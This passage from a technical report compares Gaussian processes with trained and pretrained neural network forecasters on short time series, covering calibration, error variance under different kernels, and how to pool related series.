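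The study then corrected the stated probabilities using the earliest 20% of the windows. A single correction for all steps cut the pooled error by 37% and the average error at separate steps by 19%, but it made the differences between steps larger. Similarly, a single scaling factor can't fully correct a Gaussian process whose variance grows at the wrong rate, because each step needs a different correction.

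None of these studies of pretrained forecasters includes a Gaussian process, so they don't directly test whether a well-fitted one would be more accurate or better calibrated. A fair test would use windows of 10 to 50 readings, set the Gaussian process's priors from related series, and report coverage separately at each horizon.

### When each method has the advantage

For a single series with fewer than about 100 readings, a network trained from scratch is the weakest choice. On M3 series of that length, it forecast less accurately than exponential smoothing, while a Gaussian process with sensible priors did at least as well as exponential smoothing. The studies give no fixed length above which networks forecast better. A pretrained network is competitive at any length, though probably least so on the shortest series, which contain little information about the underlying process.

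How much any of these methods can improve on repeating the last value depends on the signal's smoothness. For a rough signal with an exponential kernel, repeating the last value gives an error variance of 0.19σ_f² a tenth of a length-scale ahead, and the best possible forecast gives 0.18σ_f², so the choice of method matters little. For a squared exponential signal with three exact readings half a length-scale apart, the error variance at the next step is 0.24σ_f² for repeating the last value and 0.05σ_f² for the best forecast. A Gaussian process gets the weights for that forecast from the kernel, while a network has to learn them from examples. The Gaussian process's advantage shrinks as noise hides the smoothness.

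Gaussian processes have the advantage when the analyst knows the structure of the data, such as a period, a noise variance or uneven gaps between readings, and can write it into the formulas. Timestral, by contrast, receives only the order of the readings and markers for missing ones, without time stamps. Networks have the advantage when the structure is hard to write down, or when outside variables influence the series in complicated ways.

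Neither method's intervals can be trusted at every horizon without a check against past forecasts. For forecasts one step ahead on short series, the evidence for the best pretrained models is stronger than for any Gaussian process. The Gaussian process is better suited to decisions about totals or differences across horizons because it gives the covariances between steps. A model that outputs quantiles for each step does not, so an analyst would have to sample trajectories instead.

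The number of related series matters as much as the length of each. By the formula for linear rules, estimating 78 weights adds 5% to the error variance when there are about 1,600 examples, or 66 series with 25 examples each. An analyst with only a handful of series does better to pool them by sharing the hyperparameters of a Gaussian process. With hundreds or thousands of series, a shared network can learn patterns that no standard kernel captures. Even tens of thousands of training windows do not guarantee a large gain, since the best networks in the atmospheric seeing study beat a simple Gaussian process only slightly.
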